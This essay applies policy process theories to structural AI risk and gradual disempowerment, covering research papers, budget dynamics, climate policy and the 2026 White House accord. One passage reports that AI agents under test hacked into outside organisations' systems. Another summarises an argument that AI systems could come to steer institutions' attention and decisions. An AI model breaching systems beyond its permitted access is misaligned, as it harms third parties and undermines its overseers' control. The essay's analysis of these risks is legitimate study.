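# Policy process theories as guides to who could act on structural AI risk findings

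## What do structural AI risk findings ask for, and why is it unclear who should act?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how artificial intelligence changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or malicious user. Examples include a labour market that gradually stops needing workers and a government that comes to depend less on its citizens. Researchers have described such harms since at least 2019 and have proposed remedies ranging from new economic statistics to taxes on AI revenue. They have said much less about which agency, court or parliament would adopt those remedies, or why it would. Political scientists who study the policy process ask how issues reach governments, who fights over them, and when policy changes. Their theories were not developed for AI, and several are hard to apply to a slow, diffuse risk.

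### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) first set out the idea of structural AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits.

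Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate what this leaves out with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies fully or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly undermine nuclear deterrence. If it helps states track one another's submarines and missiles, a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

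They proposed a counterfactual test of whether a change in one person's motives or competence could greatly reduce the chance of harm. It could for misuse or an accident, but a structural risk often stays about the same whichever single actor changes course. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

A case can fall under more than one label. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

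Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to legislatures, agencies and courts as the bodies that should respond within countries, where they saw regulators' lack of resources and competence as the main obstacle. They saw no overarching authority between countries. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the AI policy community, and people to start work early on shared norms and institutions, but they did not specify who would convene that work. Their examples of past success were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which covered missiles and ozone-depleting chemicals. Inspectors can count these much more easily than they could measure reliance on AI.

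The word "structural" also makes it harder to get a government to act, because courts and regulators need a specific party to act against. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

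### Two accounts of slow harm

Two papers have since worked out how structural harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions build up and interact. These disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until an event it could otherwise have absorbed triggers a collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and eroded rights, an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and governments struggle to coordinate a global response because each faces its own crisis and failing infrastructure.

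Kasirzadeh argues that sudden risks call for central control, as in nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating risks call for a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share data with the rest, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She does not name these bodies or say who could make them share data. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. However, she leaves it to later work to determine the level at which accumulated harm becomes critical, so the network would start without a defined threshold to watch for.

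*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. If AI does the work instead, the systems need people less, and these ways of steering them lose much of their force. The paper compares the result to rentier states, which live off oil revenue and can neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need.

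Nobody has to plan this, because firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also doesn't need the triggering event that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes. In its milder version, the economy grows quickly and people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. The mechanisms are unproven, which affects how far officials will trust the researchers who propose them. But even if the argument is right, it is hard to identify a body that could step in.

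The reason is what the paper calls a shifted burden. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens regain purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The state is the obvious candidate to repair the economy, but it is itself one of the systems at risk, and the repair gives it new leverage over its citizens.

### Four groups of remedy

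Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups but name no body with the power to adopt any of the measures. The subject of their recommendations is usually "we". When companies and governments appear as actors, they are mostly sources of the pressure. Companies resist regulation to protect future profits, and states compete over AI research.

The paper first recommends collecting statistics on AI's share of economic output, kept separate from labour and capital, and on the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It also recommends tracking how much popular culture humans still create, how complex legislation has become, and how far AI takes part in lobbying and legal work. A national statistics office seems the natural body to collect some of this data. It could not do so alone, because firms hold the records of how they reach decisions, and somebody with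 legal authority would have to compel them to report.

The group of measures that aim to limit AI influence includes the most familiar policy tools: rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or trading in markets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to fund redistribution and subsidise human work. Rules and taxes suggest action by a legislature, though the paper does not name one or a committee within it. The group also includes cultural norms in favour of human agency, which no official body adopts.

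Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are weak. Each one gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A company may hand authority to AI systems even if the law is meant to prevent it. Countries that hold back may also end up poorer than those that don't, so the most powerful economies would be the ones whose people have the least influence. The limits therefore depend on international coordination, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, perhaps useful until someone finds a more lasting solution.

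Proposals to strengthen human influence are more varied. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people can understand AI systems or their outputs, AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets (markets that price an outcome if a given policy goes ahead). Parliaments would be responsible for electoral reform, which in many countries would also have to follow constitutional procedures. Companies or charities could provide the delegates and forecasting tools. The paper assigns none of these roles. It also argues that more direct popular control would probably not be enough, because a state that follows public opinion more closely is more vulnerable if AI distorts the culture in which people form their opinions.

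*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research into "system-wide alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. This research would draw on fields such as systems ecology and institutional economics. The paper implies that researchers should do the work, but it names no funder. The proposal gives governments nothing to enact yet, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

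It is unclear who should act, even though there are many candidates. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists dozens of actors who might shape advanced AI, including AI companies, chip makers, standards bodies, the State of California, UN agencies, Estonia and the film industry. It distinguishes these actors from their levers (the tools each can use) and from the pathways by which others might persuade them to use those tools. It also reports that the field has no clear, integrated map of actors, levers and pathways. Policy process theories might help fill in the pathways.

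### What policy process theories add

Policy process theories explain how issues reach governments, who fights over them, and when policy changes. Whether a policy would work is a separate question, and many sound proposals are never considered. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), an early attempt to apply this literature to AI, explains several ideas that the theories largely share.

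One is limited attention. Legislators and officials have to ration their time between problems, and they often follow the lead of a few colleagues or experts whom they trust. More information does not always help. In an example that Perry and Uuk take from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, better data can show how AIDS spreads without settling whether AIDS is a health, educational, political or moral issue. Similarly, a government could have the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want, such as AI's share of output, and still not know whether it had a tax, labour or competition problem.

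Governments have limited attention, so they leave most issues to policy subsystems, each made up of the officials, interest groups, experts and journalists who regularly deal with one policy area. One side often dominates a subsystem for years. Structural AI risk cuts across employment, taxation, elections, media and defence, each with its own subsystem. Kasirzadeh's network of sector bodies resembles a map of these subsystems, but no one in it is responsible for the connections between them.

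An issue also has to reach the agenda, the short list of matters that a government seriously considers. According to Perry and Uuk, the public must find a condition intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and people must accept it as government's business. The public is unlikely to find gradual disempowerment intolerable, since its milder form looks like prosperity. Perry and Uuk also note that people have little incentive to organise around AI risks, because the problems seem remote, costly or abstract.

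Once a proposal is on the agenda, it must pass many decision points, such as committees, legislative chambers, executives and courts. Political scientists call the ones that can stop it veto points. These points give several groups a say, which helps newcomers, but an opponent may need to win at only one to block the proposal. A limit on AI that costs companies money will meet well-funded opponents at most of them.

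From this common ground the theories go separate ways, because scholars built each one around a different question.

| Theory | Question it answers | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium | When does policy change sharply? | Governments underreact to most signals and overreact to a few, so long calm periods end in short bursts of change |
| Advocacy coalitions | Who fights over the issue? | People in different organisations who share core policy beliefs coordinate over years |
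| Causal stories | By what story does a harm become a public problem? | An account of what caused a harm also assigns blame and points to a remedy |
| Epistemic communities | Whose knowledge do officials rely on? | Experts with shared causal beliefs, tests of validity and policy aims can guide governments |
| Venue shopping | Where do people decide the issue? | Advocates take it to the court, agency, legislature or council most likely to side with them |
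| Multiple streams | What must coincide before a proposal moves? | A policy entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem during a brief favourable period |
| Policy diffusion | How does a policy spread? | One government's choice affects another's |
| Policy feedback | What does a policy do to later politics? | It creates groups, resources and expectations that shape the next round |

Whether any of them can predict events, as well as explain them afterwards, is a further question.

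Perry and Uuk wanted researchers to found a subfield called AI policymaking strategy to study how the policy process affects policy design and advocacy. Much of their paper consists of questions for that subfield, but it also gives advocates some advice. Advocates should think about the order of their proposals, since an early measure may use little political capital or, like an advisory body, make later ones easier. They should gain access to decision-makers, perhaps by working on nearer-term AI issues first. They should also build coalitions, watch for events that draw public attention, and write policies with clear goals.

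Their most useful point for structural risk is that the politics around a policy depend on what kind of policy it is. They expect a basic income, which moves wealth between classes, to become a national controversy between those who gain and those who lose, while safety standards would mostly occupy regulators, experts and business. Kulveit and colleagues put progressive AI taxes and human oversight rules in the same group of remedies, but by this reasoning the taxes would need broad public support, and the oversight rules might pass with the backing of a few agencies and the firms they regulate.

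Perry and Uuk chiefly had sudden and catastrophic risks in mind, which shows in their examples of events and images that caught public attention: AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a short film about "slaughterbots", small armed drones. A falling labour share has no obvious equivalent. They also acknowledged that they had organised their paper around a stage model of policymaking, which critics do not regard as a causal theory, and that they had not considered international governance. The omission of international governance matters more here, because Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work poorly unless many countries adopt them.

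## Why do governments ignore slow risks and then overreact?

Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that most policies barely change for years, while a few change a great deal in a short time. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They later developed it into a general account of how governments handle information, called disproportionate information processing, in which governments underreact to most signals and overreact to a few. Growing reliance on AI produces mostly weak signals, so the theory predicts a long period of neglect. It is less clear that a burst of action would follow, or that it would address the right problem.

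### From limited attention to a burst of change

Because attention is limited, policy subsystems handle thousands of issues at once, mostly out of public view. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call this parallel processing in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. They contrast it with serial processing, in which Congress and the president deal with a few prominent issues one after another. While an issue stays in its subsystem, specialists bargain over small adjustments.

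Sometimes a single interest dominates a subsystem and holds what the theory calls a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on rules that keep outsiders away from decisions and on a policy image, a simple and favourable way of understanding the policy. *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Cairney 2011), describes how insiders protect a monopoly by presenting a problem as already solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else. Civil nuclear power in the United States once had such a monopoly because people associated it with economic progress and expertise. While the image holds, insiders can absorb or deflect most pressure for change, a process called negative feedback.

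A policy monopoly breaks down when its public image worsens. Opponents of nuclear power associated it with danger and environmental damage, and people who had stayed out of the debate began to feel entitled to a say. Newcomers usually want change and attract others, so a modest shift can grow quickly through positive feedback. The issue then moves up to Congress and the president, who can make changes that the policy subsystem would have resisted.

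Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with US crime policy. The federal government had a modest role until the late 1960s. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans calling it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising too, but the simultaneous peak in all three kinds of attention stood out. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which drove the others. The three later stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to its specialists.

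A burst of government action often creates agencies and rules that shape policy long after public attention has moved on, so what people are worried about at the time matters.

A burst of policy change, or "punctuation", does not always need a dramatic cause. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand on which grains fall steadily. Most landslides are small, but an occasional one is huge, even though the last grain was no bigger than the others. Cairney warns against equating a punctuation with a single event, since the process can go on for years. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious triggering event, so this part of the theory leaves some room for action on it. Small grievances about AI could add up to a burst, but many governments and firms associate AI with growth, and that association would probably have to weaken first.

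### Why better information may not help

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, assume that governments have too much information, because interest groups, think tanks and agencies have reasons to supply it. An ideal government would weight its indicators by relevance and reliability, combine them into an index, and adjust policy as the index moved. Real officials tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the rest, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". Before the press published photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, US policymakers had plenty of information that something was wrong there, but they treated it as irrelevant.

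When officials watch the wrong indicator, their errors accumulate until they can no longer ignore what they left out, and they scramble to account for it. They therefore underreact for a long time and then overcorrect, even if everyone involved is competent and honest.

This is a problem for the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want governments to collect. A finance ministry that watches growth and employment could find both healthy while people's influence shrinks. A new series on AI's share of output would compete for attention with hundreds of others. It might help a great deal, but only if somebody had to act on it.

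Institutional friction makes the delay longer. Officials have to notice that there is a decision to make, find out what they need to know, reach agreement and carry out what they agreed. Each step has a cost, and agreement is usually expensive where several institutions share power. Jones and Baumgartner express the basic idea as

R = bS − C

where R is the government's response, S is the strength of the signal, b is the benefit it gets from the information, and C is the cost of deciding. If C is large, only strong signals lead to action.

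Jones and Baumgartner think the friction that slows policy change varies in practice, because people create it for one another. Opponents may ignore a trivial change but can mobilise against a major one. Once a major change looks likely, however, some people may join in and push for more than the evidence of the problem justified. Friction can therefore delay a response, which may still be too large when it comes.

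### What budgets show

Budgets are a good place to look for this pattern because governments record them every year in the same unit. If a government responded in proportion to many independent pressures, its yearly budget changes should roughly follow a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards one even if the individual influences do not (the central limit theorem).

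Jones and Baumgartner checked this with a simulation. They generated 10,000 values for each of five indicators and transformed each one differently, so that none followed a bell curve. When they added the five with equal weight, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to a bell curve's 3. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute to a distribution. They then gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, to imitate officials who had fixated on a single indicator. Kurtosis rose to 5.65, and the distribution had a tall, narrow peak and fat tails, meaning more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more extreme ones than a bell curve would produce.

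Changes in US budgets follow a similar pattern. Jones and Baumgartner examined the yearly percentage changes in federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical programme grew by about 4 percent a year, but the changes did not form a bell curve around that figure. Baumgartner and colleagues reported the same pattern for US states, local governments and Texas school districts, and for Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. They said that, as of 2006, every study of public budgets had found it.

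They also report evidence about friction. Congressional hearings, newspaper coverage and the introduction of bills change less abruptly than laws and budgets, which makes sense if drawing attention to an issue is easier than passing a law. More bureaucratic school districts also adjusted their spending more smoothly, perhaps because they gathered and processed information better, and US states with stronger governors had milder bursts.

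Fat tails do not prove the whole theory, though. In the simulation, one indicator carries 80 percent of the weight, so the distribution of the total mostly follows that indicator's distribution. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that a bell-shaped indicator would have made the total closer to a bell curve, and that they have no theorem for the general claim. They also had to pool different spending categories because each series was short. If some categories are much more volatile than others, pooling them can produce fat tails even when each one follows a bell curve.

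The pattern recurs in so many places that policy seems unlikely to adjust steadily everywhere. But it only describes how often large changes occur, not which policy will change next or whether a particular change was too large. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that they cannot predict when a burst of change will come or what it will lead to.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented and only illustrate how attention and friction interact. Suppose a problem starts at zero and grows by one unit a year. Policy uses the same units, so a policy of six fully deals with a problem of six. The gap is the problem minus the policy. A government acts only when it perceives a gap of six, and then expands policy by 1.5 times the perceived gap. The threshold represents friction, and the factor of 1.5 represents the bandwagon.

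| Government | Year it first acts | Real gap at that point | Size of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, closes the gap every year | 1 | 1 | 1 | Policy matches the problem |
| Threshold of six | 6 | 6 | 9 | Policy exceeds the problem by 3 |
| Threshold of twelve | 12 | 12 | 18 | Policy exceeds the problem by 6 |
| Threshold of six, reads signals at 0.3 of their size | 20 | 20 | 9 | Policy falls short by 11 |

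The government with a threshold of six does nothing for five years and then overreacts. The problem takes three more years to grow to match the policy, and the next burst comes in year 15. This government adds nine units every nine years, the same long-run average as the proportional government. The difference shows only in the distribution of changes, which is why budget researchers look at distributions. Doubling the threshold makes the bursts twice as large and half as frequent.

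In the last row, officials see only 30 percent of the problem, so they perceive a gap of six when the real gap is 20. They respond with nine units, which is an overreaction to the gap they perceive but covers less than half of the real one. The gap is back to 20 by year 29, when they add another nine. Policy then stays between 11 and 20 units behind.

With a factor of 1.5, this government overreacts only if it perceives more than two-thirds of the real gap. If it perceives less, every response falls short, however dramatic it looks. The threshold for acting determines how late and how large the response is. Friction and poor perception are worse together than either is alone. A government that also saw only 30 percent of the gap but acted every year on what it saw would never fall more than about 3.3 units behind.

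The delay matters more if harm becomes hard to reverse. If people lost the ability to correct course once the gap reached 15, the first three governments would act in time but the fourth would not. Reliance on AI probably resembles the fourth case, because job losses or scandals would reveal only part of it. Better statistics could raise the 0.3 if officials pay attention to them.

Whether the extra units count as an overreaction also depends on the definition. *Policy Overreaction* (Moshe Maor, 2012) defines it as a policy whose costs to society, real or perceived, are not offset by its benefits. By that standard, three extra units may not be an overreaction if the problem keeps growing and soon needs them. In later work, Maor argued that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately, and that it can be effective.

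### Climate change as an earlier slow risk

Climate change shows how long the delay can be, even when the evidence is clear. In June 1988, during a heatwave, the climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. The United States joined the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Attention rose again in the mid-2000s, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed a large package of climate spending, the Inflation Reduction Act, but it cut back many of the act's tax credits in 2025. Between 1988 and 2025, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 350 parts per million to more than 420.

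In *Agenda-Setting and Climate Change* (2009), written during one of the peaks in attention, the political scientist Sarah Pralle asked how advocates could keep the issue high on the agenda when many people who accepted that the planet was warming still ranked it below other concerns. Her advice included reporting simple indicators regularly and emphasising local effects and workable solutions.

The history fits the friction account fairly well, since attention rose several times without producing a major federal law. The 2022 act also passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax on AI revenue could in principle pass this way, but a rule requiring human oversight of critical decisions probably could not. So the taxes that Perry and Uuk expect to be more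 controversial might face fewer procedural obstacles in the United States.

Unlike people worried about AI dependence, climate advocates also had an agreed measure in carbon dioxide, an international scientific panel, and floods and heatwaves that people could see. They still waited 34 years for the 2022 act.

### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that agents it was testing had probably broken into an outside company's systems. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Because these events were hard to ignore, the theory would lead us to expect a jump in attention, then strong resistance to legislation, and perhaps a burst of policy.

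Congress did face friction. The White House had proposed a blueprint for AI legislation in March, but The Center Square, a news service, reported that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber. Leaders of both parties had also responded coolly to a bipartisan proposal from six lawmakers. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that a dispute over preemption, the removal of states' power to pass their own AI laws, could derail federal legislation. By late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

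The executive branch moved faster. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company also promised an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

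The accord is voluntary. It creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the text allows that turning the steps into law may make sense later. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In early December the White House announced dates for the first steps. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and by the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

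The accord was a quick response to the summer's incidents, but hardly an overreaction. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of advanced models before their release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. It describes the accord as a step in the other direction, towards corporate "self-policing". The incidents were therefore followed by a lighter commitment than the one before them, which fits poorly with a simple story in which a shock produces a burst of regulation.

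The accord responded to the dramatic events but did not address dependence on AI. It contains no statistics on reliance, no limits on handing decisions to AI and no taxes. A company could meet every commitment while its customers delegated more and more to its models. The accord's success might even encourage this delegation, since its measures aim to give customers and the public more confidence in AI systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On the same day, Trump ordered a revamp of America.gov that would let people find federal services through an AI chatbot, a small step that increases reliance on AI.

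The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, might take a broader view. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. That scope could include dependence, but nothing obliges the force to consider it.

Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported in March, before the summer's incidents, that states had passed dozens of AI laws on matters such as child safety, transparency and whistleblower protection. So governments had not simply neglected AI until a shock arrived. Baumgartner and colleagues allow for this, because states can act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda. But these laws also dealt mainly with identifiable harms and company conduct.

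One episode cannot confirm or refute a theory about distributions, especially if the theory would also fit a larger burst next year. To test it fairly, researchers would need to track AI hearings, laws and budgets over many years and check whether laws and budgets change more abruptly than hearings do.

### Governments that respond in proportion

Thermostatic models are more optimistic. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Christopher Wlezien (1995) argued that when government spends more on something, the public wants less additional spending on it, and that officials respond to these changes in demand. Policy then follows opinion roughly in proportion. For AI, this suggests that growing public unease would lead to limits, which would reduce the unease.

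There are some signs of the first half of this process. In June 2026, the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that growing public anxiety about AI's effects on jobs, communities and the environment had fuelled Democratic proposals, some of them sweeping. These concerns are much closer to dependence than hacking is. But the proposals had not become law, and public opinion can act as a thermostat only if people notice the problem. In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people feel prosperous while they lose influence, so they may not ask for limits. The model also relies on officials needing public approval, and AI could weaken that need.

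The best evidence that governments can learn to respond in proportion comes from a much narrower field, fisheries. *Information Processing in the European Union's Common Fisheries Policy* finds that the EU's limits on how much of each fish stock boats may catch came to follow the signals about those stocks more closely over time. Disproportionate responses are therefore not inevitable, and proportionate ones may be more common where officials make the same decision regularly and have a clear measure to guide it.

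EU ministers set most fish catch limits every year on scientific advice. A comparable arrangement for AI might have a statistics office publish an annual measure of reliance and require a regulator or parliamentary committee to respond in public. That body would not have to wait for a scandal, but it would need to know what level of reliance is too high. Fisheries scientists can estimate how many fish a stock can lose, whereas Kasirzadeh left the question of how much accumulated harm is too much to later work.

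### Misdirected attention as a cause of disempowerment

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that misdirected attention is the main cause of disempowerment and also delays the response to it. "Post-AGI" refers to a future in which AI systems match people at most kinds of work and help run governments.

In his account, AI systems select which events people see and favour whatever holds their attention, so institutions focus on visible crises. Repeated crises pull analysts and money away from prevention, until institutions lose the ability to do it. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive beside AI, so officials delegate more. The systems keep applying the values people gave them years earlier, and people lose the skills to challenge them. AI systems effectively make the decisions, even though voters still elect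 governments.

Parts of the argument are plausible. Emergencies do take staff away from long-term work, and people lose skills they stop using. Sahoo also proposes things researchers could measure, such as how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations.

His simulations, however, establish very little. Human capacity to make decisions, C, changes each year according to

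C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α if capacity goes unused)

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity (8 percent a year in the main version), and α is the rate at which disuse erodes it (9 percent). The equation has no term for training, hiring or rebuilding. Capacity can stay level or fall, but it can never rise. Sahoo presents it as robust that his model crosses a point of no return whichever rates he tries, after anything from 8 to 50 years. But a quantity that only ever shrinks will eventually fall below almost any threshold. He also reports that his full package of reforms leads to a recovery, which this equation cannot produce.

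Sahoo's check against real data has a more basic problem. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which he describes as a drop from about 86 percent of all federal spending to about 52 percent. But total federal spending in 2007 was around $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion would have been closer to 5 percent. Even with correct figures, a decline in one country's budget would not show that lost expertise caused it. Sahoo acknowledges that he used a single country, uncertain rates and a smooth model that leaves out sudden collapses and deliberate attempts to provoke outrage.

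His main remedy could still be worth considering without the simulations. He wants prevention bodies to have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that politicians cannot take the money during a crisis. This friction would protect long-term work, but it would also make the budgets hard to raise if the problem grew faster than expected. A constitutional amendment is also among the hardest things for any government to pass. An ordinary statute that gives an agency multi-year funding would be easier to enact, but a later legislature could undo it more easily.

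## How can a harm that no one intends become a policy problem?

Legislators will fund efforts to prevent dependence on AI only if they see it as something that people cause and could stop. People put up with many bad conditions because they regard them as fate. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the political scientist Deborah Stone (1989) argued that a condition becomes a political problem when people come to see human action behind it. They come to see it through causal stories, which explain who or what caused a harm and so suggest whom to blame and what to do. Gradual disempowerment is hard for advocates to present this way because it can happen without anyone planning it.

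### Four kinds of cause

Stone sorted causes by two questions: whether somebody guided the action, and whether anybody intended its consequences.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional cause: a company knowingly sells a harmful product | Inadvertent cause: a side effect that people did not foresee, or harm from carelessness or neglect |
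| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person following orders, carries out somebody else's design | Accidental cause: an earthquake or bad luck |

The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists hurricanes, floods and sometimes ill health as accidents. Its examples of intentional harm include companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution. Advocates and their opponents argue over which category a harm belongs in because the answer affects who has to change. People accused of causing harm on purpose often reply that it was an accident or a side effect.

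Road deaths show how much can depend on who is blamed. American safety campaigns long blamed careless drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader blamed manufacturers who knew of safer designs and did not use them. General Motors unintentionally helped his cause by hiring private detectives to investigate him, for which it had to apologise at a Senate hearing. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars.

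Gradual disempowerment fits best under inadvertent cause. A manager may deliberately replace staff with AI to cut costs, but she does not want voters to lose influence and probably does not think about it. People can also tell the story in other ways, each leading to a different remedy.

If people describe the harm from automation as an accident, they blame nobody, so governments help those affected adapt, with retraining or unemployment pay, and leave the pace of automation alone. If they describe it as inadvertence, they fault managers and officials for not looking ahead. The natural remedies are then impact assessments before an agency hands decisions to AI, rules on human oversight, and the statistics on reliance that Kulveit and colleagues want. This account may become more persuasive over time, because a firm that has heard the warnings cannot easily claim ignorance.

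In a story of intent, AI companies are to blame, which supports harsher measures such as damages, bans or break-ups. There is some evidence for this story. OpenAI's charter commits the company to building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This shows that the company intends to automate work, but not that it intends to weaken citizens' control over government. In the mechanical version, designers are responsible because the systems do what people built them to do. This supports changing the designs, for instance so that a person makes the final decision by default.

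The inadvertent version is weaker when it targets individual firms. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, one firm changing course would probably do little to reduce the danger, and a more careful firm may lose business to a less careful one. Governments are a better target because they could set a common rule but have not, and Stone counted neglect as a form of inadvertence. But governments also compete with one another, which limits this version too.

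Stone also considered stories of complex cause, in which harm comes from many institutions interacting over time. She thought they were of little use in politics because nobody controls the whole system, which leaves nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. In practice, they have much the same political effect as calling the harm an accident. Much of the research on structural AI risk tells this kind of story. Advocates therefore have to simplify it, and they may lose what was distinctive about the research.

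Governments have sometimes dealt with unintended harm without settling who was at fault. Until the early twentieth century, an American worker injured on the job usually had to prove that the employer was negligent, and could lose if the worker or a colleague had been careless. Wisconsin introduced a lasting compensation scheme in 1911, and most states followed within a decade. Under these schemes, employers paid for injuries whoever was at fault, and workers in return gave up most of their rights to sue. A tax on AI revenue could similarly make firms pay towards a harm without accusing them of anything. But an injury at work has an identifiable victim, employer and date, while nobody can say when a particular citizen lost influence, or to which company.

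### A story without a villain

The narrative policy framework is a method for studying policy stories systematically. McBeth, in *The Portneuf School of Narrative*, names Stone's *Policy Paradox* as one of the two works that most influenced its development. The framework divides a story into four parts. The setting is the background of facts, laws and places that the teller treats as given. The characters include victims who suffer, villains who cause the suffering and heroes who could end it. The plot links characters and events over time, and the moral is the policy that the story recommends. Researchers code these parts in speeches, advertisements and news reports, and run experiments to test how persuasive different versions are, including versions in which the villain causes the harm on purpose.

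CBS News introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which imagines a manufacturer called Hammer Co. The boss pays the staff well and has known their families for years. A technology company then starts selling robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that can run the office. The boss does not want to fire anyone, but a competitor buys the robots and most customers only want the cheapest hammer, so the boss replaces everyone. CBS News then asks readers to imagine every company making the same choice, until people have forgotten how to make hammers and can no longer check the systems that do.

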